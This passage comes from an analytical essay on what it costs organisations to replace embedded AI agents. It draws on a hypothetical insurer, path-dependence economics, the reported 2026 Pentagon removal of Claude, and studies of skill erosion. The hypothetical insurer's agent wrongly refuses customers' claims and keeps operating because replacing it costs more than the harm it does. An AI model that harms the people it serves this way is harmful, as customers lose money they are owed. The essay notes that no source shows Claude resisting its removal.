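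Price also affects whether leaving is worthwhile. If the supplier overcharges by €700,000 over the same period, the insurer saves that money by leaving, so only €350,000 of other harm is needed to justify the switch. Overcharging therefore makes a customer more willing to leave over other problems, so an agent that stays cheap can do a good deal of damage before anyone finds it worth replacing.

The formula's weakest assumption is probably that a new agent learns at a steady rate. It will meet ordinary exceptions every day and learn them quickly, which would make the true cost lower than gT/2. But it may not meet the river valley's late damage until after a wet autumn. In the worst case, where the new agent stays €100,000 a month behind for the whole year and then catches up all at once, the threshold is €1.65 million. The managers have to decide before they know how quickly the new agent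 will learn.

More seriously, H omits any harm that doesn't cost the insurer money. If a customer doesn't get €2,000 for a ruined kitchen floor, she loses €2,000 and the insurer saves it, unless she complains and wins or takes her business elsewhere. If customers' losses eventually cost the insurer a quarter of what they lose, it will tolerate up to €4.2 million of harm to them before it replaces the agent.

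### Whether staying is a mistake

Nothing so far shows that the insurer has made a mistake. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis argue that discussions of lock-in usually go wrong by concluding that somebody chose badly because change is expensive. They sort path dependence into degrees to keep the two claims separate.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm, as when someone who once parted his hair on the left does so for life. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. Only third-degree path dependence involves an error, because people knew of a better, feasible course and didn't take it. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of changing like any other cost, so a factory behaves sensibly if it keeps an old machine because a new one would cost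 more than it saved. By the same reasoning, the insurer behaves sensibly when it accepts €800,000 of harm to avoid a bill of €1.05 million.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that the famous examples are weak. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, made the standard typewriter keyboard the classic example of how long-forgotten events can still constrain people who are free to choose. His evidence included a claim that typists who retrained on a rival layout, the Dvorak keyboard, would recover the cost within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis had examined that history in an earlier article and say that it doesn't support David's account.

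Liebowitz and Margolis give a more detailed account of video recorders. Sony launched its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. It had chosen a cassette the size of a paperback, which limited the recording time. JVC's larger VHS cassette held more tape, and the VHS machine that RCA began selling in 1977 could record for four hours. VHS was ahead within months, and by the middle of 1979 it was outselling Beta in the United States by more than two to one. Technical reviewers found no consistent difference in picture quality. If this account is right, buyers abandoned the early leader because they wanted the longer recording time a rival offered, which is nearly the opposite of lock-in. Sydow and colleagues still described Beta as technologically superior in 2009, but Liebowitz and Margolis have better evidence on this point.

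Keyboards and video recorders don't prove that organisations will get stuck with bad AI agents. But the threshold is the same. An insurer that sensibly decides to keep its agent still has less effective control than it had in its third month, whether or not anyone is to blame.

The critique is also less reassuring about companies than about markets. Liebowitz and Margolis expect real errors to be rare because the people who would gain from a change will pay to bring it about. The owner of a better technology can subsidise its first users and recover the money later. The customers the insurer refused can't do this, because they don't know each other, most of them don't know that the agent is at fault, and they have no way to pay an insurer to replace its software. In a later encyclopaedia entry, *Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) say that claims of lock-in to inferior options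 lack empirical support in private markets, but concede that less is known about "nonmarket contexts". A department whose managers act on instructions and budgets is arguably one of these.

Their test is still useful if the managers apply it to the earlier decision about records. Keeping the agent today may not be an error, but failing to keep better records may have been. In the example, usable records save the insurer €450,000 if it replaces the agent. If keeping them for the three years costs €60,000, they are worth having as long as the chance of replacing the agent is above about 13%. Managers who could have worked this out at the start but didn't made a mistake of the third degree.

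### Whether better AI makes leaving cheap

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* optimistically forecasts that AI agents will soon do much of the work of switching systems themselves. The formula at least shows what that would be worth.

The forecast looks most plausible for migration, because converting files, rewriting prompts and connecting payment systems are software work, which current agents do best. If M falls from €300,000 to €50,000, the threshold drops from €1.05 million to €800,000. T could fall as well, because a replacement system can work through forty thousand closed claims before it goes into use instead of waiting for live ones. If that cuts T to three months, the threshold drops to €350,000, a third of the original figure, which removes most of the managers' problem.

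But the closed claims include all the wrongful refusals. A new agent that learns from the old one's decisions will learn its exceptions but also the faults that led the organisation to replace it. Somebody has to review the claims and decide which refusals were right, a judgement the managers couldn't make when they first wanted to change the agent's instructions. If the staff who could make that judgement have left, M should also include the cost of replacing their skills.

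A trial that runs both systems side by side is also hard to shorten. Damp in the river valley shows up months after the flood, however good the software is, so a trial meant to catch this sort of error has to last for months.

Suppliers may also make leaving harder. Farrell and Klemperer find that incompatible products are often more profitable, especially for a dominant firm with many existing customers, and that sellers can create switching costs by contract, for example with rebates for customers who stay. If AI makes the technical work of leaving easy, suppliers will have more reason to use contracts and restricted exports instead, and an AI agent can't convert files that the supplier won't hand over.

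An organisation also forms habits around a system that no file records. The consultancy BCG uses the term "cognitive lock-in" for when an organisation has embedded its data and working context so deeply in a model, a platform or the systems around it that changing any of them becomes prohibitively difficult. BCG's warning signs include a team that can no longer explain why it does something, because it relies on the model's reasoning, and a business that shapes its strategy around what the model does well. BCG adds that open-weight models, which a company can run itself, don't remove the problem, because the company may come to depend on one version of the model or on the people who operate it.

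The article urges chief executives to build a protective layer around their company's knowledge, which is the sort of work consultancies sell. It doesn't name the companies in its examples or give measured switching costs. But the sign about strategy points to a problem that migration software would miss. If the insurer has rewritten its policies over three years so that the agent can process them easily, a replacement agent would have to work with those policies as well as the notes, and rewriting the policies again means dealing with lawyers, regulators and customers.

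Better AI can also raise the threshold. An agent that learns faster will know more about the insurer after three years, so g rises. If T has fallen to three months and M to €50,000, g would have to reach about €570,000 a month to bring the threshold back to €1.05 million. That is more than five times the figure in the example. It seems unlikely for an agent that only settles household claims, but is easier to imagine for one that also sets premiums, chooses repairers and decides which frauds to pursue.

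## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

The imaginary insurer kept its agent because leaving would have cost more than it saved. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, by contrast ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It did so although Claude was by then part of its intelligence work and the country was a day away from war with Iran. The removal took a little over seven months.

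### How Claude reached the classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Much of this use came through other companies. FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers* reports that Anthropic and the software company Palantir announced a partnership in November 2024 to offer Claude to the government through Amazon's cloud. Palantir also makes Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Palantir made a deal to use Anthropic's tools in Maven in the second half of 2024, according to Judson, Wingrove and Eastland's *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products*.

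From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers. That July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. In March 2026, Manson and Eastland's *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk* reported that until recently only Anthropic's AI system could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

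Contractors and former officials told the BBC that military analysts used Maven to find satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline). Officials also used Claude when compiling one-page briefs for their superiors.

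Using Claude for this work did not change the model. According to evidence before the California court, which the government did not rebut, a deployed model stays the same until it is replaced, and Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon types into it. Anthropic did draw on feedback from government customers when it built Claude Gov, but most of the system's information about the Pentagon must have been in the prompts, workflows and agents that Palantir and the Pentagon's own developers had built around the model.

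### The dispute and the order to remove it

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a contract term that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out the first reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. The Pentagon argued that the military decides how to operate within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto over its decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation.

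Two courts later gave that warning different weight. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic could access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered later versions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one indefinitely. On that view, the original problem was dependence on a supplier, which would have existed even if Claude had been easy to remove.

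Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept the term, and Anthropic refused the day before. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and would stop using its services within six months.

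News reports date the designation variously to February and to early March, because they mean different steps.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the designation and the six-month limit |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the formal determination |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives a letter dated 3 March |
| 5 March | A defence official tells reporters that the Pentagon has notified Anthropic |
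| 5 or 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders removal within 180 days |

The designation therefore dates from 3 March, while the six months began on 27 February. There were two designations under two laws, and Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive one of the determinations, also dated 3 March, until 19 March. The California court and Bot Mutiny's summary of the D.C. Circuit's opinion give dates for the removal order that differ by a day, which hardly matters.

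The end date matters more. Six months from the announcement was 27 August, and 180 days from the removal order was 1 or 2 September. A lawyers' note, Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, gives the deadline as 30 September, which may be a later target the Pentagon set after missing the first.

### Why the Pentagon needed months

Several civilian agencies received the same order on the same day and stopped using Claude within about a week. The California court's record shows that the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude on 27 February, and that the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to find out what depended on Claude and what could replace it.

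These agencies were not fighting a war, and most did not have to deal with classified networks. Many had also had little time to build on Claude, since the government-wide agreement offering it dated only from August 2025. Nobody seems to have published how well their work went afterwards, so the comparison covers only how fast they could stop. It still suggests that the right to cancel was much more useful to an agency that used Claude as a separate tool than to one that had built other systems around it.

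Pentagon officials expected Claude to be hard to remove. Mint's *Pentagon taps Boeing, Lockheed Martin in first step to blacklist Anthropic* reports that two days before the deadline, the Pentagon asked the two companies how much they relied on Claude. It also cites an unnamed senior official who told Axios that disentangling it would be very painful. Michael made a similar point publicly after the removal began. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* quotes him as saying, "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop."

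Certification was one source of delay, because a new model can't go onto a military network until the Pentagon has tested and approved the system that contains it. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one, according to a Reuters article carried by Air Force Times. An unnamed contractor said only that it could take months.

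Saunders's figure was evidently too high for most of this work, since it would have pushed the removal well into 2027. The Pentagon may have hurried the approvals. At least one rival may also have already had permission to operate in the classified cloud, since Manson and Eastland wrote that Claude had been the only model there "until recently". The near-monopoly still slowed the removal. In September Michael called reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute, because the Pentagon would have had the same problem if its only model had fallen behind competitors. The Pentagon has since signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

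Maven needed a new model, and Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of its software, according to one of two people familiar with the system who spoke to Reuters. Both said that Maven used many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Pentagon developers had also made their own agents for searching large amounts of data, and expected to lose them in the change.

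Another model may respond differently to the same prompts, so an engineer who moves a Maven workflow to a new model has to check that the workflow still picks out the right things from the same satellite images. In a wartime intelligence system, an unnoticed change in behaviour could be very dangerous.

Some work went back to people. One official told Reuters that staff were querying large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, a job that Claude used to do. So the Pentagon still had people who could do at least some of the work, though presumably more slowly. There are no public figures for how much work slowed down or how many mistakes staff made with the replacements.

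There is even less evidence on retraining. A contractor complained that the Pentagon's career IT staff "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI" when the order came. Some of those operators probably had to learn how another model behaves, but nobody has said how long that took.

None of the officials, contractors or judges in these accounts describes Claude resisting its removal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help take Claude off the Pentagon's systems if the Pentagon wanted another supplier. The case therefore provides no evidence about an AI system that acts to stay in place. It is also only loosely comparable to the case of the insurer's agent, which ran a department for years and kept its own notes. In most of the uses that reporters described, a person asked Claude to search, analyse or summarise something.

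### Staff who waited for the order to go away

Reuters, relying mostly on anonymous sources, reported that several users put off replacing Claude. A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. If so, they were adding to the workflows that someone would later have to move. The chief information officer of an unnamed federal agency planned to delay, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle before the deadline. Other staff complied. One official, who thought the change wasteful, said that "no one wants to end their career over this".

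Some of the delays were probably disobedience, but a sensible manager could also have delayed. Suppose that moving one workflow takes forty hours of developer time, and the manager thinks there is an even chance that the two sides will settle first. Waiting saves twenty hours on average. If the two sides don't settle, the developer has to do the same forty hours of work later, in more of a hurry, and the Pentagon bears most of the consequences of the delay.

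She had reasons to expect a settlement. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on contract language. On 26 March the California court temporarily blocked one of the two designations, but in April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Around then, according to news reports in the California court's record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws in software. Few developers would have known about the email, but the court rulings and the reports about Mythos were public.

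Contractors could comply either by committing to another supplier at once or by removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly if the Pentagon reversed its decision. The second option would require them to keep the old prompts and connections working while they built new ones.

The insurer's calculation omitted this obstacle by assuming that once the managers decided to leave, everyone would carry out the decision. At the Pentagon, an order from the top depended on thousands of people who had their own work to finish and their own guesses about whether the order would last. An order that looks likely to be reversed is harder to carry out, even when the person who gave it had full authority to do so.

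### How much was still running in September

On 10 September, about two weeks after the original six months had ended, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

By contrast, several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude in the last days of September or the first days of October for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and in operations against Iran. Multiple sources said that Claude was embedded in Maven. The natural reading is that it was still there, although the report does not date that statement.

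Both accounts could be partly true. Palantir might have switched Maven's main functions to other models months before, while some users kept older workflows that used Claude. Michael also didn't explain whether his 90% measured systems, users or the amount of computing, and the remaining 10% could have included some of the most important work. If the BBC's sources are right that Claude was still widely used, his figure makes the removal look more complete than it was. He was in charge of the policy and had reason to present it as a success. The contractors and former officials also had reasons to talk up a tool they liked or had built on, and some of the former officials may have known about current use only second-hand. Without an inventory from the Pentagon or Palantir, I would not treat either account as settled.

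On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". A spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement, which confirms that the Pentagon said it but is not independent evidence that it was true. If the statement is accurate, the removal finished 39 days after the announced six months ended, and about five weeks after the deadline in the removal order. If the deadline was properly extended to 30 September, the removal was only a few days late.

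Lauren Kahn, a former defence official who studies military AI at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed "these things are not just plug and play". That seems right, but the Pentagon did remove Claude, a deeply embedded system, during a war. It had undisputed authority to stop using Claude, and several large companies were eager to supply a replacement. A company might take longer if it had one possible supplier and a small IT department, or be much quicker if it had no classified networks.

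The statement also does not establish whether the work had recovered, either before or after the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that the transition had "been great", that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them much better than Claude, and that they found xAI's Grok far faster than both.

Earlier in the removal, the contractor who spoke to Reuters had called Claude the best and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither man offered a survey or a test as evidence, and a fast answer may be wrong. The models also changed between the two conversations, so users could have preferred Claude in the spring and another model by September.

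Another official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes at home, with a Claude subscription he paid for himself, what took four hours on government systems. He blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, where he could not build agents or connect the AI to his inbox. A different model under the same limits would presumably have frustrated him just as much, so the twelvefold difference probably doesn't measure the loss from giving up Claude.

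### Whether Claude could return

The court cases had not ended by late November. On 27 August the California court struck down the designation under the narrower of the two laws, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the broader law by two votes to one. The majority held that this law requires no bad motive, while the dissenting judge thought it did not cover a supplier openly enforcing its own terms.

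On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request.

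Also on 20 November, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his answer that it was not using Claude for "war activities", for supply-chain activities or for the things that Anthropic refuses to allow. This is narrower than the flat statement of 5 October. He may have been speaking loosely, but his answer does not rule out other uses, such as finding security flaws with Mythos, which he had described in May as a separate matter.

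A victory for Anthropic would remove the label but would not require the Pentagon to buy anything. Even the California court, which ruled against the government on most points, said the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. If the Pentagon did want Claude back, the contractors who kept their old prompts and connections could restore it fairly quickly. The others would have to move their workflows a second time, away from models their staff had spent most of a year learning to use.

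## How staff lose the ability to do the work themselves

When the Pentagon withdrew Claude, some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel, and they could evidently still do it. In 2015, a group of accountants in Northern Europe also went back to Excel after their employer withdrew a system. Although several had years of experience, they found that they no longer knew how to produce the figures they were legally responsible for.

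Skill erosion is the loss of people's ability to do a task after a machine has taken it over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants. Designers automate routine work because they consider people unreliable, yet they still expect people to step in when the machinery fails. People who no longer do the routine work get out of practice, so they are badly prepared to step in when they are most needed. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of an automated plant had once run it by hand, experience their successors would lack.

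### An accounting firm goes back to Excel

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes accountants at a firm of nearly 1,000 people, which it calls AccComp. From 2008 the firm used a program, which the paper calls FAMSyst, to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machinery. These assets lose value over time, and companies record the loss as depreciation.

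The work is harder than it sounds, because accounting rules and tax rules can give different figures for the same asset. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. It writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules let it write off a quarter of the remaining value each year. The two figures differ by €15,000 in the first year and €8,750 in the second, so the accountant has to carry a difference of €23,750 into the third. If nobody keeps track, the books and the tax returns diverge, and the cause is very hard to find years later.

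The accountants entered what an asset cost and how to depreciate it, and FAMSyst calculated the figures and filled in a report that matched the tax office's own form. It worked very well. AccComp withdrew it after seven years only because senior managers wanted one central accounting system instead of several. The replacement had no special functions for fixed assets, and the managers did not fully realise how much the accountants relied on FAMSyst.

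The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people between 2016 and 2020. Thirteen worked at AccComp, two at FAMSyst's supplier and one at a national association of accounting firms. The researchers had gone to AccComp to ask about automation in general and learned of the problem by chance. Only four interviewees had experienced skill erosion themselves, and nobody had tested the accountants' skills before FAMSyst arrived, so most of what we know about those seven years depends on memory.

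### How the accountants stopped practising

An accountant could make this task less burdensome either by practising until she was quick at it, which takes a long time, or by giving it to a program, which helps the same day. AccComp sensibly chose the program. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe what followed as a set of loops in which each change reinforces the others.

The accountants assumed all was well without checking. They had good reason to, since the tax office used to send frequent questions and now hardly sent any. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, said relying on FAMSyst had been safe because it worked.

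The accountants began to pay less attention to how FAMSyst calculated its figures. The program had a help key that showed the steps, but they rarely pressed it. They also stopped keeping up with tax law. Another accountant, Amy, often tuned out during internal training because the supplier would update the program whether she listened or not. Finally, they stopped checking the results. When the tax office asked about an unusual item, their colleague Mary copied FAMSyst's suggested answer into her reply.

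None of the accountants noticed their skills declining, because they no longer did the task by hand. The decline would have made the task harder to do manually, which gave them even more reason to rely on the program.

The managers also contributed to this. FAMSyst freed the accountants for other work and caused no visible trouble, so they saw little reason to insist on training. They had appointed one accountant as the "key user", who took outside courses and taught the rest. The others could skip the courses, and nobody tested what they knew. The key user disliked the decision to withdraw FAMSyst and left soon afterwards, and much of the remaining expertise was lost.

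FAMSyst's explanations may even have made this worse. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that the accountants felt safe not looking things up because the help key and the supplier's training reassured them that they could do so whenever they needed to. An agent that gives a reason for every refusal could easily reassure the insurer's managers in the same way.

### The errors and the relearning

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same case, gives more detail about how the errors came to light. It says AccComp used the software for over a decade, while the later paper dates the software's introduction to 2008.

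Before the change, the accountants told the managers which features they wanted in the new system, but they could not list everything because they did not know everything that FAMSyst did. The planners left out one item as a "luxury feature", and it turned out to be the function that allocated the differences between the accounting and tax figures.

For months nothing seemed wrong. Then the tax office and some clients began to ask why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the differences since the change. The 2018 paper gives this period as two years, but quotes an accountant who says they noticed after one. A client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures. The firm hired consultants from FAMSyst's supplier, who traced the differences and produced correct reports. One accountant believed the authorities would otherwise have imposed sanctions.

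The accountants regained the skill largely by doing the work. They opened old client records in a part of FAMSyst that still ran offline, copied its tax forms into Excel and worked backwards from the figures to see how the system had calculated them. They also studied its manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments. AccComp held workshops on example cases, had the accountants write manuals, and sent them on Chamber of Commerce courses, which were now compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, their skills were clearly improving.

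Neither paper establishes whether the staff ever got back to their 2008 level, and neither gives the cost in money. AccComp paid for the consultants and the courses, and the work also took up staff time. One accountant, who had mainly done general bookkeeping, now spent most of her time on fixed assets and did not like it. The accounting manager complained that this manual work used up almost all of the firm's thin margins, though he saw some good in having to understand the subject again. The firm later automated some of the repetitive parts in the new system, but tried to spread the knowledge across the whole team.

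According to the 2018 paper by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, one accountant had never managed fixed assets before FAMSyst, so the program had kept her from learning the skill and she had little to recover. She was the kind of successor Bainbridge had warned about.

The insurer's managers weighed the harm their agent did against the cost of replacing it. AccComp's managers could not make that comparison properly because they did not know that their staff had lost the ability to do the work, which was one of the largest obstacles to withdrawal. They therefore found the withdrawal easier to decide on, but had more trouble carrying it out.

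### From accounting software to AI agents

FAMSyst was rule-based software. The supplier's staff wrote its rules and updated them when the law changed. It did not learn from its work the way an AI system might.

This made AccComp's recovery easier than the insurer's might be. FAMSyst's rules came mostly from tax law, which anyone can study, and the supplier's consultants could explain the rest. The insurer's claims handlers could not learn about their river valley from a Chamber of Commerce course. The accountants could also work backwards from FAMSyst's forms because the program followed fixed rules. Claims handlers could not fully do this with an AI agent, because some of its decisions would come from weights that nobody can read.

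In another respect, AI agents may be less harmful to skills than FAMSyst was. *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating effect* (Athow, 2025) quotes Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, as saying that FAMSyst was in a way "too perfect". An agent that makes an obvious mistake every week gives staff a reason to keep checking its work, and checking gives them some practice. If this is right, the risk grows as agents improve.

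Four people's memories are weak evidence. The accountants had also asked for the automation back, so they had a reason to stress how hard the work was without it. The unallocated differences are stronger evidence because they were errors in the accounts, although poor planning of the new system also contributed to them. Nobody knows how often such things happen. Penttinen says firms rarely let researchers study their failures, and a firm that took work back without trouble would have little to report.

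In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for judgement and expertise that an organisation loses by adopting an AI system and does not get back by removing it. The term is useful because managers are likely to assume, mistakenly, that the skills return when the system goes. But Frimpong presents no new evidence about skills, relying here on Bainbridge and the 2018 AccComp paper.

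The paper's own two cases don't show that staff lose this ability either. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that marked down women's applications, but nobody has published a verified account of how the tool affected recruiters' judgement. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to pick out childcare benefit claims for fraud checks and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Investigators documented the debts, the poor compensation and the fall of the government, but these findings don't show whether officials could still assess a claim themselves.

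### Doctors who worked without AI again

The best-known measurements of this loss of skill come from doctors who use AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

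A study at four Polish centres compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the 1,443 examinations. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later examinations. The drop was still linked to AI after the researchers allowed for other factors.

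*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in this study alone. The review also notes that the researchers did not assign anyone to AI at random and looked at short periods in one country, so different patients, the season or an existing trend might explain the drop. The study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. That period includes a pandemic winter, which makes a change in the patients more plausible.

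Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost a skill. An experienced doctor seems unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Perhaps the doctors had got used to the marks on the screen and searched less carefully without them, a habit they might break within days. The comparison does not show how long the effect lasts, which matters most for reversal.

Other studies suggest the opposite. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, treats a study by Okumura and colleagues as a "reassuring signal" about colonoscopy with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI later did better-quality work than those who had trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors. Still, beginners could well benefit from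 a machine that points out what they missed, even if experienced doctors become less careful.

The question was still open, so Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran another trial, this time in Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, they studied doctors with different levels of experience. The trial was prospective, meaning that they planned it before collecting the data, which generally gives stronger evidence than a search through old records.

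The doctors also differ from the insurer's staff because they were still doing colonoscopies without AI. A claims handler who only answers the phone is more like the accountants at AccComp.

### A model in which lost skill hardly returns

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, go much further than either case. They argue that when people work with a sufficiently capable AI, their skills can collapse and may take centuries to return. The argument rests on a mathematical model with two main quantities. H is human skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and D is the share of the work that people delegate to the AI. Skill changes over time as

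dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning. People learn only from the work they still do (1 − D), and they learn more slowly as they approach complete skill (1 − H). They also build on what they already know, so learning is proportional to H plus a small number ε, which represents what a complete beginner can pick up through education or training. The second part is forgetting, which increases with how much people delegate and how much skill they have to lose. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, respectively.

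A second equation describes delegation:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate. γ and δ set the strength of these effects. Delegation lowers people's skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate still more.

Park and colleagues ran this as a simulation with 100 people and different values of K.

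| AI capability K | Average human skill H at the end |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The paper calls the point of steepest decline K\*, and it lies at about 0.85. The "enrichment paradox" is that a better AI leaves people much less capable, just as a richer food supply can destabilise populations of predators and prey. No experiment has observed such a threshold, and the paper calls K\* a hypothesis. The number also depends on people's starting skill, which is about 0.8 in the simulation, just below the threshold. By the model's logic, a less skilled team would fall behind a weaker AI and begin to hand over its work sooner.

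Now suppose that the organisation withdraws the AI. D falls to zero and forgetting stops, which leaves

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

In the simulations, α is 0.05 and ε is 0.01. With these values, a person with no skill gains 0.0005 per unit of time, while a person with half of complete skill gains about 25 times as much. Solving the equation gives the time people need to reach half of complete skill.

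| Skill when the AI goes | Initial gain per unit of time | Time to reach H = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0005 | 92 |
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 0.011 | 17 |

Recovery is slow when skill is near zero because people have almost nothing to build on, but it is much faster than Park and colleagues claim. They give about 2,000 units for a start at zero, which seems to ignore how learning speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere they give 77.8, which is roughly the equation's result for a start at 0.01.

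Losing the skill takes a similar time. If people delegate everything and β is 0.03, as in the simulations, their skill takes 77 units of time to fall from 1 to 0.1. These numbers do not support the paper's claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

### What happened at AccComp and what the model omits

The paper predicts that people whose skills have fallen far enough will stay near the lowest skill level for any practical length of time, even without the AI. AccComp's accountants were clearly improving within two years, but their skills had never fallen that low. Sue had long experience, and the head of the department knew the subject very well. The case is therefore evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the model for a firm that still has some skill, but it is a poor test of the model for a firm that has none.

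AccComp's experience does fit two other features of the model. The accountants regained their skill through practice, which is how skill recovers in the equation. FAMSyst also hardly ever failed, and in the simulations people keep more of their skill when the AI sometimes fails, because each failure makes them do the work themselves.

The model's treatment of hiring suits a whole society better than a firm. In the simulations with turnover, newcomers have the average skill of the group they join, so a group that has lost its skills recruits people without them. When newcomers have a fixed skill of 0.5 instead, the collapse still happens, only more slowly. A firm like the insurer, however, could hire an experienced claims handler from a competitor and have somebody competent at work next month. This would fail if its competitors had delegated their claims too. Hiring would also do little for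 the exceptions, because no outsider knows them.

The equation includes teaching only as a small constant, ε. When Park and colleagues raise ε from 0.01 to 0.25, the recovery time falls from 77.8 units to 28. AccComp's courses, workshops and consultants probably had a similar effect. The paper recommends that organisations keep up training and documentation for this reason.

The model does not represent written records separately, because it uses a single number for everything that people can do. The accountants learned a good deal from old client files. The insurer's handlers could learn from the agent's notes in the same way, if the notes include the reasons for each exception.

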